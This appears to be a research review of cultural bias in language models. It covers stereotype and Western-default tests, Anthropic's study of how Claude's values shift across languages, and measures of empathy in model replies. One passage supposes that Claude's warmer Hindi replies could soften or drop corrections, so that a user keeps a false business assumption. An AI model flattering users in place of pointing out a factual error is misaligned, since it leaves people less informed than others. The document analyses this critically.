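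*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025), one of two follow-up studies that used newer models, translated the sentences and found that bias scores were lower in English than in Arabic in nearly all cases. In English, the scores for names and places fell to between 15% and 30%. Food and drink remained a problem in both languages. Some of what looks like a preference for Western culture is difficulty with Arabic words that have several meanings. "Makloube", for example, is a dish, but the same Arabic word also means "flipped", whereas "lasagne" can only be food. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked to pick out place names from Arabic texts, it found 95.6% of the Western ones and 80.7% of the Arab ones. In English it found nearly all of both.

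*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025), the other follow-up, extended the test to nine Asian languages, including Korean, Urdu and Malayalam. Four open models (Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse) assigned a higher probability to the Western item in 30% to 40% of comparisons, even in sentences such as one about what to try on a trip to Korea. That is better than chance, but a Korean reader would find many of those choices absurd.

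None of these models is current. The method is also hard to apply to commercial models, because it requires the probability of every candidate item, which many companies don't reveal.

### Tracing what a model mentions to a country

Users see finished text rather than probabilities, so *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had models write freely and then checked where the things they mentioned came from. A typical prompt asks for about 50 words on a person having dinner. One version names no culture, another says which country the person is from, and a third gives only a name, such as Juan. The prompts cover food, drinks, clothing, books, music and transport in 13 languages and refer to 19 countries and regions. Seven models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and four small open models) answered each prompt 500 times.

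GPT-4o-mini then picked out the relevant items from each text, and a program looked them up in Wikidata, a public database that gives each entry its own number. *To Kill a Mockingbird* and its German translation, *Wer die Nachtigall stört*, share the number Q212340, so the program counts them as one book. Some words match several entries ("Lemon" is both a fruit and a film), so the program keeps only entries whose links to broader categories lead to a relevant one, such as food. Wikidata also provides each item's country of origin.

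This yields four measures. Granularity is how specific the items are, so a named dish scores higher than "vegetables". Diversity is the number of different items. Cultural specificity is the share of items that come from a given country. Consensus is the number of items a model mentions in both of two languages, divided by the number it mentions in at least one of them.

When a prompt names no culture, the culturally specific items in a model's text can reveal a Western default. The table shows where these items came from in texts by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

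| Prompt language | Local country | Italy | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 8.9% (Japan) | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Turkish | 5.6% (Turkey) | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Hindi | 4.4% (India) | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Korean | 3.9% (South Korea) | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 3.1% (China) | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Arabic | 0.2% (United Arab Emirates) | 1.3% | 1.1% |

In most of these languages, the model mentioned more things from the local country than from the United States or Italy. Most items came from none of the 19 countries or had no recorded origin, as expected for common things such as rice or a bus. Arabic appears to be an exception, but the United Arab Emirates was the only Arab country in the study, so an Egyptian or Lebanese dish would not have counted as local. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a general bias towards Western culture is too simple a description. The language of the prompt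 seems to have influenced this model more than any fixed Western preference did.

When the prompt did name a country, specificity usually rose most in English. For India, it rose by 17 percentage points with English prompts and 9 with Hindi ones. The researchers suggest that models respond better to cultural cues in English because they were trained on more English text. But Wikidata may also contribute to the gap. The MAKIEVAL program searches it for an item in the language of the prompt and then in English, so a dish written in Hindi script could go uncounted if Wikidata has no Hindi name for it. While compiling Camellia, Naous and colleagues found 253 Indian dishes in Wikidata with Hindi names and only 24 with Malayalam names. A manual check of the program gave good results overall, so missing names are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

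### One book for a whole country

Diversity, measured as the number of different items, is a direct test of flattening. In the starkest result, DeepSeek-V3 chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 texts when prompted in English about a person from the United States reading a favourite book. A reader would notice this fault only by comparing the texts.

Across all prompts, DeepSeek-V3 mentioned 14.6 different items on average and Llama 3.1 8B mentioned 36.7, even though DeepSeek-V3 is far larger. A model that could name thousands of books can still have a low count if it gives the most likely one every time. If a user asked it for a list of ten, it would probably give ten. Flattening in this sense depends partly on how a model selects from what it learned in training.

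All seven models date from 2023 or 2024, so the study doesn't establish whether current models repeat themselves as much. In their study of stories, Wu and Piper found similar repetition in the morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but those models are not current either.

### What people say matters in their own culture

Testing for misplaced emphasis requires asking people what they would emphasise. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, April 2026) used a survey that asked 5,629 people in 13 countries which "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" they considered most important in their culture. It analyses the answers from nine of the countries: Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea.

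Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the answers into 11 categories, such as cuisine, sport and religious rituals, plus one for everything else. Each country's profile is the share of its labels in each category. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku each write 425 texts about every country, labelled the topics in those texts, and compared the resulting profiles with those from the answers.

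The models' profiles were much flatter than people's because models gave encyclopaedic answers that covered nearly everything, while people named one or two things. GPT-4o and Claude also matched people's priorities less well for countries culturally further from the United States, though this trend is based on only nine countries. Gemini showed no such trend. All three models made nearly the same errors, with correlations of about 0.97, which MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues take as evidence of a bias shared through training. They compare it to the gaze of a tourist who notices exotic sights but misses the underlying values.

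The survey can't show that people cared more about values than the models did. On average, 45% of the labels on people's own answers were for architecture and physical spaces, and only 7% were for values, norms and beliefs. Italians named the Colosseum, Germans the Berlin Wall and Indonesians the temple of Borobudur, which are all sights that a tourist would list. The word "artifacts" in the question may have steered people towards monuments.

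The method may also have produced the flat profiles. People were asked what matters most and often answered in a few words, while most of the models' prompts asked for general information about a country, such as "Tell me everything you know". Gemini was told to label each person's answer with the one category that fitted best, although some of the published examples have several labels. For a model's text, it was told to list every topic that appeared, so a long text that mentions all 11 topics gets about 9% for each, even if it is mostly about one of them.

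Flat profiles would also make the models' errors agree. In Japan, 56% of people's labels were for architecture. Three models with flat profiles would each give it about 9% and miss by the same 47 points, even if their training had nothing in common. A fairer test would ask the models the survey question and limit their answers to one sentence. For now, misplaced emphasis is the least well established of the four faults, and the study does not include any current model.

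### Stereotypes in sentences and stories

Stereotyping is the best documented cultural bias in model-written text. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) separates favourable stereotypes from unfavourable ones because praise can also imply that all members of a group are alike.

Naous and colleagues (2023) also had models write stories in Arabic about characters with Arab or Western names. The word "poor" was more typical of stories about Arab characters, and "wealthy" was more typical of stories about Western ones. Stories about Arab characters often opened with the character being born into a "poor and modest family". Both GPT-4 and JAIS-Chat, a model built for Arabic, wrote openings like this.

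For *SHADES*, Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 43 native and fluent speakers of 16 languages to find out which stereotypes exist outside English. The speakers wrote down stereotypes they knew from places where they had lived, translated them through English into the other languages and marked where people would recognise each one. They collected 304 stereotypes from 37 regions, and those about gender were by far the most widely shared.

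Each stereotype has at least one contrasting sentence about another group. Take "nail polish is for girls" and the contrast "nail polish is for boys". Let *B* be the words that both sentences begin with, *S* the rest of the stereotype and *C* the rest of the contrast, with |*S*| and |*C*| their lengths in tokens (words or pieces of words). The bias score is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\log P(S \mid B) - \frac{1}{|C|}\log P(C \mid B)$$

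A positive score means that the model assigned the stereotype a higher probability. If "girls" has a probability of 3% and "boys" 2%, the score with natural logarithms is about 0.41. The researchers report gender results for Qwen2 and Llama 3 in Chinese and English. The highest average was 0.43, for the largest Qwen2 model on Chinese stereotypes about women. The smallest Qwen2 model had the average closest to zero, so the larger models were not fairer.

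A model may assign a high probability to a common saying because the saying appeared often in its training data, so a high probability does not amount to agreement. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a high probability may even be desirable for sayings. In many of the sentences, swapping one group for another also requires other changes. For example, replacing "women" in "Working women can't be good mothers" means replacing "mothers" as well. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), which reused the data, discarded such sentences and others with an unsuitable structure, leaving 194 stereotypes in English and 158 in Chinese.

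The researchers also asked chat models directly whether they agreed with each stereotype. Bloomz was among the models that most often disagreed. But when asked whether it *disagreed*, it often gave answers that implied agreement with the stereotype, which suggests that it tended to say no to either question. In Arabic, Bengali, Hindi and Marathi, the models consistently failed to give meaningful answers. All the models in the study are old and open, so SHADES is more useful today as a collection of stereotypes than as evidence about current systems.

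Newer models do very well on tests that ask about stereotypes openly. Claude 4.6 Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social bias. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models still stereotype when they write fiction. It gave 23 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4, one fact about a main character, such as a religion or an income, and a situation, such as a job interview, and left them to invent the rest. The 79 possible facts, 36 situations and 10 languages produced about 650,000 stories across the models.

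Three other models then recorded each character's age, job, religion and so on. For a given fact *a* and an invented trait *b*, the researchers calculated

$$\text{lift}(a,b) = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}$$

If 5% of all characters worked in finance but 15% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 3. The researchers kept the 1,580 associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. They then asked 247 people in Britain whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype.

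By that standard, all 23 models produced harmful associations, from about 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve linked Jewish characters with finance, and all of them linked non-binary characters with the arts. More capable models were no better. Some associations depended on the language. In English stories, immigrants from Latin America tended to have little education, while models linked living in the countryside with being illiterate almost only in languages associated with developing countries.

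Lift measures how much more common a trait becomes, not how common it is. A rise from 1% of characters to 2% could pass the threshold, so most Jewish characters may still have had other jobs. The judges were also British and about 90% white, and Le Jeune and colleagues warn that these judges may have missed stereotypes that would offend people elsewhere. Still, the stories came from models released as recently as early 2026, so stereotyping is the only one of the four faults with good evidence from nearly current models. The stories also show that a near-perfect score on a bias quiz is a poor guide to a model's fiction.

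### Suggestions in a user's own writing

Bias could also enter text that people regard as their own. Suppose a woman in Delhi is writing about her favourite festival with a model that suggests text as she types. If it suggests Christmas, she has to reject that before writing about Diwali. If it suggests a generic sentence about family and presents, she may accept it, and her text about Diwali becomes a little more like one about Christmas.

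CAMeL, MAKIEVAL and StereoTales can't detect this, because they examine only what a model writes by itself. To measure it, researchers would need to compare what people from several countries write on the same subjects with and without a model's suggestions.

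## Does the same model behave differently when the language changes?

Earlier tests suggest that changing the prompt language affects some parts of a model's replies more than others. Zhao and colleagues found that it influenced which dishes and books a model mentioned, but Haslett and colleagues found that asking in Chinese only slightly reduced a model's American lean. Neither test covered how a model treats the person it is talking to, which Anthropic has since studied in real conversations.

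### Values in 309,815 conversations

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* compared replies from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) in the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. A "value" in this study is something a reply visibly favours, such as accuracy, encouragement or harm reduction. According to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Anthropic does not attribute values to Claude as an agent.

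The researchers started with the 3,307 values that Anthropic had identified in Claude's replies for *Values in the Wild* (2025), and merged those with similar meanings by hand, which left 339. They then sampled 309,815 conversations from two weeks in May 2026 in which the user had given Claude a subjective task, one that called for judgement. There were about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each conversation and marked which of the 339 values appeared in the replies. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

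Those extra labels serve as controls. Suppose Hindi speakers mostly wanted help after a quarrel and Russian speakers mostly wanted an essay criticised. Claude would seem warmer in Hindi even if it handled each kind of request identically in both languages. Anthropic therefore adjusted for the task, the topic and the user's values, in effect comparing replies to similar requests from similar-sounding users. Adjusting for the user's values matters because a cheerful message is likely to get a cheerful reply.

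Because 339 values are hard to compare across 20 languages, Anthropic's researchers reduced them to four axes using dimensionality reduction, the family of methods that includes the principal component analysis behind Tao and colleagues' map. The method identifies values that tend to occur in the same conversations. For example, replies marked as warm are often also marked as encouraging, and less often as rigorous or accurate. One axis can therefore run from warmth and encouragement to rigor and accuracy, and a conversation's position on it depends on which group is stronger.

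| Axis | First end | Second end | Leans to the first end in | Leans to the second end in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | Accommodating what the user wants | Guarding against risk and harm | Arabic | English |
| Warmth–rigour | Encouragement and care | Accuracy and precision | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth–brevity | Explaining at length | Doing only what the user asked | English | Arabic |
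| Candour–execution | Admitting uncertainty | Giving a polished, confident answer | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude's behaviour varied most across languages on warmth–rigour and candour–execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude showed warmth through polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Warmth here is broader than expressed empathy because it includes humour as well as concern.

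Anthropic's comparison of its models gives an idea of how large such differences can be. On a scale from warmth to rigour, measured in standard deviations across all conversations, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.17 towards warmth and Opus 4.6 averaged 0.10 towards rigour, a gap of 0.27. If the positions follow a bell curve, a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation would be warmer than a random Opus 4.6 one about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Conversations in two languages that far apart would overlap just as much. But with about 15,500 conversations per language, even a gap of 0.03 would be unlikely to arise by chance, so the study can detect differences that a user might not notice in a single reply.

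### How far to trust the four axes

According to The Decoder, the four axes capture about 15% of the variation between conversations that remained after the controls. This figure measures how much detail the axes keep, not the share that language explains. It is low, but the axes aren't meaningless, since four axes would capture only about 1.2% if the 339 labels were unrelated and all varied equally. The axes still leave out the other 85%, so Claude might treat tradition or family duty quite differently in Hindi and Russian without the difference showing much on any axis.

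The names of the axes are also slightly misleading, because the two ends of an axis aren't always opposed. Conversations with more warmth tended to have less rigour, and those with more deference tended to have less caution, but The Decoder reports that the ends of the other two axes could appear together in one conversation. Claude's lean towards candour in Dutch therefore doesn't mean its Dutch answers are less useful.

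A more serious doubt is that Sonnet 4.6, the labeller, may judge replies differently depending on their language. Hindi has a respectful word for "you", *aap*, which is normal between strangers, and English has no equivalent. If Sonnet counted *aap* as a sign of politeness, it could give a Hindi reply a label that it would not give an English reply with the same content. Chorna's *SPLIT* benchmark is a reason to take this seriously, because her jury of models agreed poorly with a Ukrainian speaker about whether replies suited the language and culture.

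Anthropic checked some labels by hand and tested the labeller on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. Translation should keep the content the same, so a label that changes may be due to a fault in the labeller or to the translation itself. For example, a translator into Hindi has to choose a form of "you" and may make the reply more polite than the original. Anthropic does not rule out some remaining bias. In *Values in the Wild*, human reviewers found that the extracted values fitted the conversation 98.8% of the time, but this doesn't show that a model would find the same values in a translation.

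Anthropic is somewhat reassured that the results match people's impressions of its models. For example, users had remarked that Opus 4.7 hedges more than the others, and the company had described Sonnet 4.6 as warm at launch. The Decoder objects that agreement with the company's own descriptions is not an independent check. The agreement also concerns only differences between models, and checking the differences between languages would require asking Hindi and Russian speakers how Claude comes across to them.

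The controls are also imperfect. A label such as "feedback on a business plan" does not capture how good the plan is. If people who write in one language tend to submit more polished work, Claude will have less to correct in that language. An experiment can avoid this problem by sending the same request in each language.

### The same test in English and Chinese

*Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, tested OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE in English and Chinese using measures from cultural psychology. Some tests concern social orientation, which is how far people define themselves as individuals or through their relationships. Others concern cognitive style. When a colleague arrives late, for instance, an analytic thinker tends to blame the colleague's character, while a holistic thinker looks to circumstances such as traffic.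 According to MIT Sloan, where Lu teaches, the models' answers were more independent and analytic in English and more interdependent and holistic in Chinese. Psychologists associate the first pattern with Americans and the second with Chinese people.

Sun and Wang (2025) dispute that conclusion in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*. They object that the seven tasks had only 4 to 12 items each and that two models can't represent all language models. Lu and colleagues collected 100 responses per measure in each language, according to National Law Review's *Generative AI’s Hidden Cultural Tendencies* (2025). Repeating the same few questions gives a more precise average for those questions, but it doesn't show whether other questions would give the same result.

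Sun and Wang then ran their own version with eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and ERNIE 4.5. They wrote new items because the originals were not public, and they required the models to give reasons. The table shows which models' answers differed significantly between English and Chinese.

| Task | Items per language | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
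| Collectivism and belief in change | 60 | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| Explaining people's behaviour | 30 | ERNIE, GPT, Qwen |
| Accepting or rejecting logical arguments | 30 | None |
| Expecting relationships to change | 30 | GPT, Kimi |

No task showed an overall effect of language, and Sun and Wang conclude that the effect is minimal, but their table suggests a more mixed result. Seven of the 32 comparisons (eight models on four tasks) were significant, when chance alone would produce one or two. GPT, one of the two models in the original study, showed a language effect on two of the four tasks. In the task about explaining behaviour, the models were told to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, which may well have removed the difference the task was meant to detect.

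Sun and Wang sent their criticisms to *Nature Human Behaviour*, which replied that the criticisms did not fundamentally challenge the original conclusions. Together, the two papers support the modest claim that language shifts some models' answers on some psychological tests. The shifts are too irregular to show that a model thinks like a Chinese person when prompted in Chinese. Gemini, Claude and Grok showed no significant difference between languages on any of the four main tasks.

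*Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, an October 2026 article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, describes a later study in which researchers in China gave five chatbots a personality test, the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2. The test scores people on five broad traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 3.5 and Mistral's Le Chat each took it 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese, and Le Chat also took it in French. In the results, published in *Royal Society Open Science*, several of the models had different scores in different languages.

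Those scores probably don't describe a personality. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) criticise the use of Big Five tests on language models in *Personality Without Persons?*, and Meyer and colleagues traced most of the differences between models on such tests to a tendency to favour one end of the scale. The same tendency could produce differences between languages. The inventory balances statements that describe a trait with statements that describe its opposite, so a model that agreed with everything would get a middling score on every trait. If a model agreed more readily in Chinese than in English, all five of its traits would seem weaker or more moderate in Chinese. Repeating the test thirty times would not remove this artefact, but would make it look more reliable.

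### Closer to the speakers, or just different?

A model may reliably answer differently in different languages without adapting to culture. It adapts only if its answers in a language are closer to those of the people who speak it than its answers in another language are. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) describes a study in which Arora and colleagues had three models from before ChatGPT fill in a missing word in statements about values, in 13 languages. The models' answers differed significantly between languages, but the differences did not match those in surveys of people.

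In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o-mini. They used 13 survey questions about whether actions such as divorce, political violence or cheating on taxes can be justified, answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked the model each question ten times in every language used by the World Values Survey or European Values Study, keeping the surveys' own wording.

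They then combined the languages into a score for each country. In Canada, 76.9% of respondents had answered in English and 23.1% in French. If the model gave divorce an 8 in English and a 9 in French, its score for Canada would be 0.769 × 8 + 0.231 × 9, or about 8.2. To compare two countries, or two languages, the researchers took the root mean square of the differences over the *n* questions that both had answered:

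$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - b_i)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two scores on question *i*. If they differ by 1 point on one question and by 3 on another, the distance is √((1 + 9)/2), or about 2.2. Squaring makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones.

The model's answers varied substantially between languages, but this variation did not reproduce the differences between countries. The answers matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also differed less between WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries than the survey responses did.

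Most of this convergence came from the questions on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the answers in all languages stayed near the range typical of WEIRD countries. The paper contradicts itself about whether this made the model too restrictive or too permissive. One passage describes the model as more restrictive than people outside WEIRD countries, but the discussion says its answers converge towards the WEIRD range, where people are more accepting. Only the second account fits the convergence, and it implies that the model was generally too permissive for the other countries.

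The opposite happened on political violence. People nearly everywhere reject it, so a model that matched the views of each language's speakers would give similarly low scores in every language. GPT-4o-mini's scores instead varied across languages, with many near the middle of the scale. This is the clearest case of a model's answers changing with the language without matching the views of its speakers. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on how the model interprets the term, including how severe the violence is. A translation may evoke a riot in one language and an assassination in another.

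Some of the mismatch was unavoidable. In seven countries, from Morocco to Iraq, the surveys were only in Arabic, so the model had one set of answers for all seven and could not match each country. GPT-4o-mini is also too small and old for us to infer much about current systems from its exact scores.

A model that ignored the prompt language and always gave Western answers could still match Western countries better. *LLMs and Cultural Values* addresses this by comparing the effect of the prompt language with that of an explicit instruction to answer from a country's perspective. The researchers gave ten models 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's survey in 11 languages and collected 332,640 responses. Native speakers corrected the translations.

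Changing the prompt's language and naming a culture in the prompt both changed the models' answers. Naming a culture brought them closer to people's answers than using its language did, and doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. Language seems to act more like a weak hint about where the user comes from than a way to access a distinct set of values, since we would then expect the combination to help. Whatever the prompt, the models remained biased towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. They gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance.

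The same paper cites two exceptions. Kharchenko and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers about individualism correlated with people's in languages with plenty of training data, the only significant match among five models and five of Hofstede's dimensions. Individualism is close to what Lu and colleagues called social orientation, so their result for GPT may reflect a real but narrow adaptation. Cahyawijaya and colleagues found a correlation with human data using a broader set of 87 values.

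### One business plan in Hindi and Russian

To illustrate what its results could mean, Anthropic describes two hypothetical people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. They may come away with different impressions of how good it is. For example, if the plan assumes that half the visitors to a shop will buy something, the model might ask in Russian what evidence there is for that figure, but in Hindi praise the owner's ambition and gently suggest another look at the sales estimate.

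This could be courtesy. Languages have different conventions for criticism, and a reader who knows them can recognise an objection contained in a compliment. Dev and colleagues' framework treats adapting tone and register to local norms as part of cultural fluency. On that view, being equally blunt in every language would be insensitive. English bluntness isn't a neutral standard, and Claude may be too harsh in English.

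The difference could also be unequal service. If the Hindi reply is so gentle that the owner still believes his false assumption, he may lose money that the Russian owner saves. He never chose the gentler treatment, and may have asked a machine because his friends were too polite. He could ask for harsher criticism, but only if he suspected Claude was holding back.

Vicario and colleagues distinguish questions that have a correct answer from moral judgements. A model should answer the first kind the same way in every language. Moral judgements have no such external check, so variation between languages might reflect a real difference between cultures. Responding to a business plan involves both kinds of judgement. Whether half of all visitors will buy something is a question of fact, so a model should tell the owner about the problem in any language. It can still vary how it breaks the news,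 which is a matter of manners.

Anthropic's axes don't distinguish between Claude adding praise while keeping all its corrections and Claude dropping the corrections, because both move a conversation towards warmth. The descriptions of rigour are some cause for concern because they include correcting details and asking for evidence, which are part of a reply's content as well as its tone. Separate counts of warm and rigorous values in each language would show whether Hindi speakers get more encouragement, less criticism or both, but not whether the criticism they get is the important criticism.

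The causes are also uncertain. Anthropic suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data, and that a language whose data is mostly professional writing may teach different values. Claude may also be following the conversational norms of each language. The grouping of English with Russian could reflect either the amount of data or these norms, because Russian is far more common on the web than Hindi and Russian speakers have a reputation for direct criticism.

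Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave, does not specify how values should vary between languages. Anthropic says it doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable and that deciding would require the views of the people who speak each language. *LLMs and Cultural Values* deliberately takes no position, because variation can bring a model closer to its users' values but also makes it less consistent. For the business plan, a direct test would be to plant the same errors in Hindi and Russian versions, count how many Claude points out in each, and ask native speakers what they think of the plan after reading the reply. If Hindi readers notice the same problems as Russian readers, the extra praise has done them no harm.

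## How is empathy in a model's reply measured?

Anthropic's warmth axis was broader than expressed empathy. Researchers have built narrower measures, but these don't all count the same things. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Davis complains that everybody has a definition of empathy and nobody agrees.

### Scoring the words of a reply

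The EmpatheticDialogues corpus (2019), by Hannah Rashkin and colleagues, contains 24,850 short English conversations. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* how 810 paid online workers produced them. One worker received one of 32 emotions, such as "proud" or "anxious", and described a situation that fitted it. A second worker, who didn't know the emotion, responded. Raters then scored the responses from 1 to 5 for empathy, relevance and fluency. Only the empathy score concerns feelings, and it doesn't identify which part of a response led to the score. Researchers have since made Japanese and Korean versions of the corpus.

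EPITOME (2020), by Ashish Sharma and colleagues, divides empathy into three components. Emotional reactions express warmth, compassion or concern. Interpretations communicate understanding of the person's feelings and experiences. Explorations are attempts to find out more about them. A rater scores each component 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). Sharma and colleagues developed the framework on 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from TalkLife, a peer-support network, and from mental health forums on Reddit.

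Suppose a student writes, "I failed the exam again and I can't face telling my parents." Somebody replies, "I'm so sorry. You must be dreading their disappointment more than the resit. Have you told anyone yet?" A rater could give this reply 2 for emotional reactions, because it states concern openly, and 2 for interpretations, because it names a particular feeling and its cause. The question would get 1 for explorations because it asks about a fact rather than the student's feelings.

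The guess about the parents' disappointment may be wrong, since the student may be more afraid of losing a scholarship, but a rater who sees only the text would probably still give it a 2. Telling the student that the university allows a third attempt would not raise the score, because no component measures useful information.

Raters can also disagree about the same reply. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a reply to a lonely person said that being alone is difficult, mentioned that the writer had reconnected with an old friend, and asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" Three experts gave it 1 for both interpretations and explorations. They found the question superficial and thought it left the person to look for support elsewhere. A crowdworker, someone paid to do small tasks online, gave it 2 for both and took the story about the friend as a sign of understanding.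 That reading is plausible, since friends often show understanding by describing similar experiences of their own.

### Tests with an answer key

Emotional-intelligence tests don't use raters. A typical question describes a situation and asks what the person feels or what would help, and the test's designers decide the correct answer in advance. Language models have done well on such tests. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which models scored higher than people.

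Their own test was harder because it had no list of options. They took 300 first-person accounts of emotional experiences, hid any word that revealed the emotion, and asked Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to name it. The models matched the person's own label only 12% to 18% of the time. These figures probably understate what the models understood, because a model that answers "humiliated" when the label is "ashamed" may be marked wrong. Multiple-choice tests can overstate understanding, because the correct word is among the options.

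Malik and colleagues call this skill affective empathy, though most psychologists would call it cognitive empathy. The test measures whether a model can recognise an emotion, not how it would reply. For example, a model could correctly pick "ashamed" and then tell the student to work harder.

### When experts agree, and when a model agrees with them

Kumar and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge can replace an expert. They used 50 English conversations from each of four data sets: EmpatheticDialogues, the Reddit part of EPITOME, Perceived Empathy and Lend an Ear. Perceived Empathy has nine questions about matters such as how understood or cared for a reply would make someone feel. Lend an Ear has six questions and counts some behaviours as faults, including dismissing emotions and giving unsolicited advice.

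Three experts in communication answered all 21 questions, each for 50 conversations. The researchers compared their marks with those of crowdworkers and of three models, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the main analysis. They measured agreement with weighted kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

Kappa is 1 minus a fraction. The numerator is the average squared difference between two raters' marks for the same conversation. The denominator is the average squared difference when each of one rater's marks is paired with every one of the other's. A kappa of 1 means the marks are identical, and 0 means the raters agree no more than they would by chance. Unlike the correlation coefficient *r*, kappa is also lower when one rater is stricter than the other. For the person who gave 1, 3 and 5 and the judge who gave 2, 3 and 4, the numerator is 2/3 and the denominator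 is 10/3, so kappa is 0.8 although *r* is 1.

Median agreement was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between crowdworkers and the experts. The table shows some of the questions included in these medians.

| Question | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts | Crowdworkers with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
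| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Empathy (EmpatheticDialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validating emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Experts agreed most on behaviour visible in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice. They agreed much less on whether a reply showed understanding, which is closer to what most people mean by empathy. Some questions also overlap heavily. In Perceived Empathy, the experts' other marks largely predicted their marks on eight of the nine questions, so nine scores may contain little more information than one or two.

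The comparison favours Gemini in two ways. Its marks were compared with the median of the three experts' marks, which is less erratic than any one expert's. This helps explain how Gemini could agree with the experts on interpretations better than they agreed with each other. Its prompt also included three examples that the experts had scored. The experts were co-authors of the paper, and one had trained with another, so other specialists might agree with them less.

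Gemini agreed least with the experts on whether a supporter had dismissed someone's emotions. In one conversation, the supporter said, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody has. Gemini agreed here, but its overall kappa of 0.17 suggests that it often marked dismissal differently. A developer who relied on such a judge could count questions and advice with some confidence but might not notice when a model dismissed users' emotions. Whether judges work as well in other languages is a separate question.

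### Experts and recipients

Agreement with experts doesn't show that a reply made anyone feel understood. The Perceived Empathy data can test this because Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had 501 people describe a difficult situation, sent each a written reply, and asked how heard it made them feel. Kumar and colleagues found that on the questions the recipients had also answered, their ratings agreed weakly with crowdworkers' (a median kappa of 0.33) and hardly at all with experts' (0.11).

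The experts may be wrong about what comforts people. Kumar and colleagues suggest instead that recipients and crowdworkers both rate generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar. Crowdworkers did give higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Since nobody can check a recipient's private reaction, a study should report whose ratings it used and not treat one group's ratings as a substitute for another's.

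### AI replies rated above human ones

In most comparisons of human and AI empathy, bystanders read about someone else's experience and rate the replies. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four such studies with 556 people. They wrote ten accounts of personal experiences, five happy and five unhappy, and collected replies from people and a version of GPT-4. Participants rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5.

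In the first study, the human replies came from the best five of ten online writers. The 54 participants, who didn't know which replies were AI-generated, rated GPT-4's replies 4.08 on average and the human replies 3.50. The effect size (Cohen's *d*, calculated here as the average gap divided by the standard deviation of participants' individual gaps) was 0.73. If those gaps follow a bell curve, about 77% of participants rated the AI replies higher. GPT-4's advantage was 0.85 points for unhappy experiences and 0.32 for happy ones.

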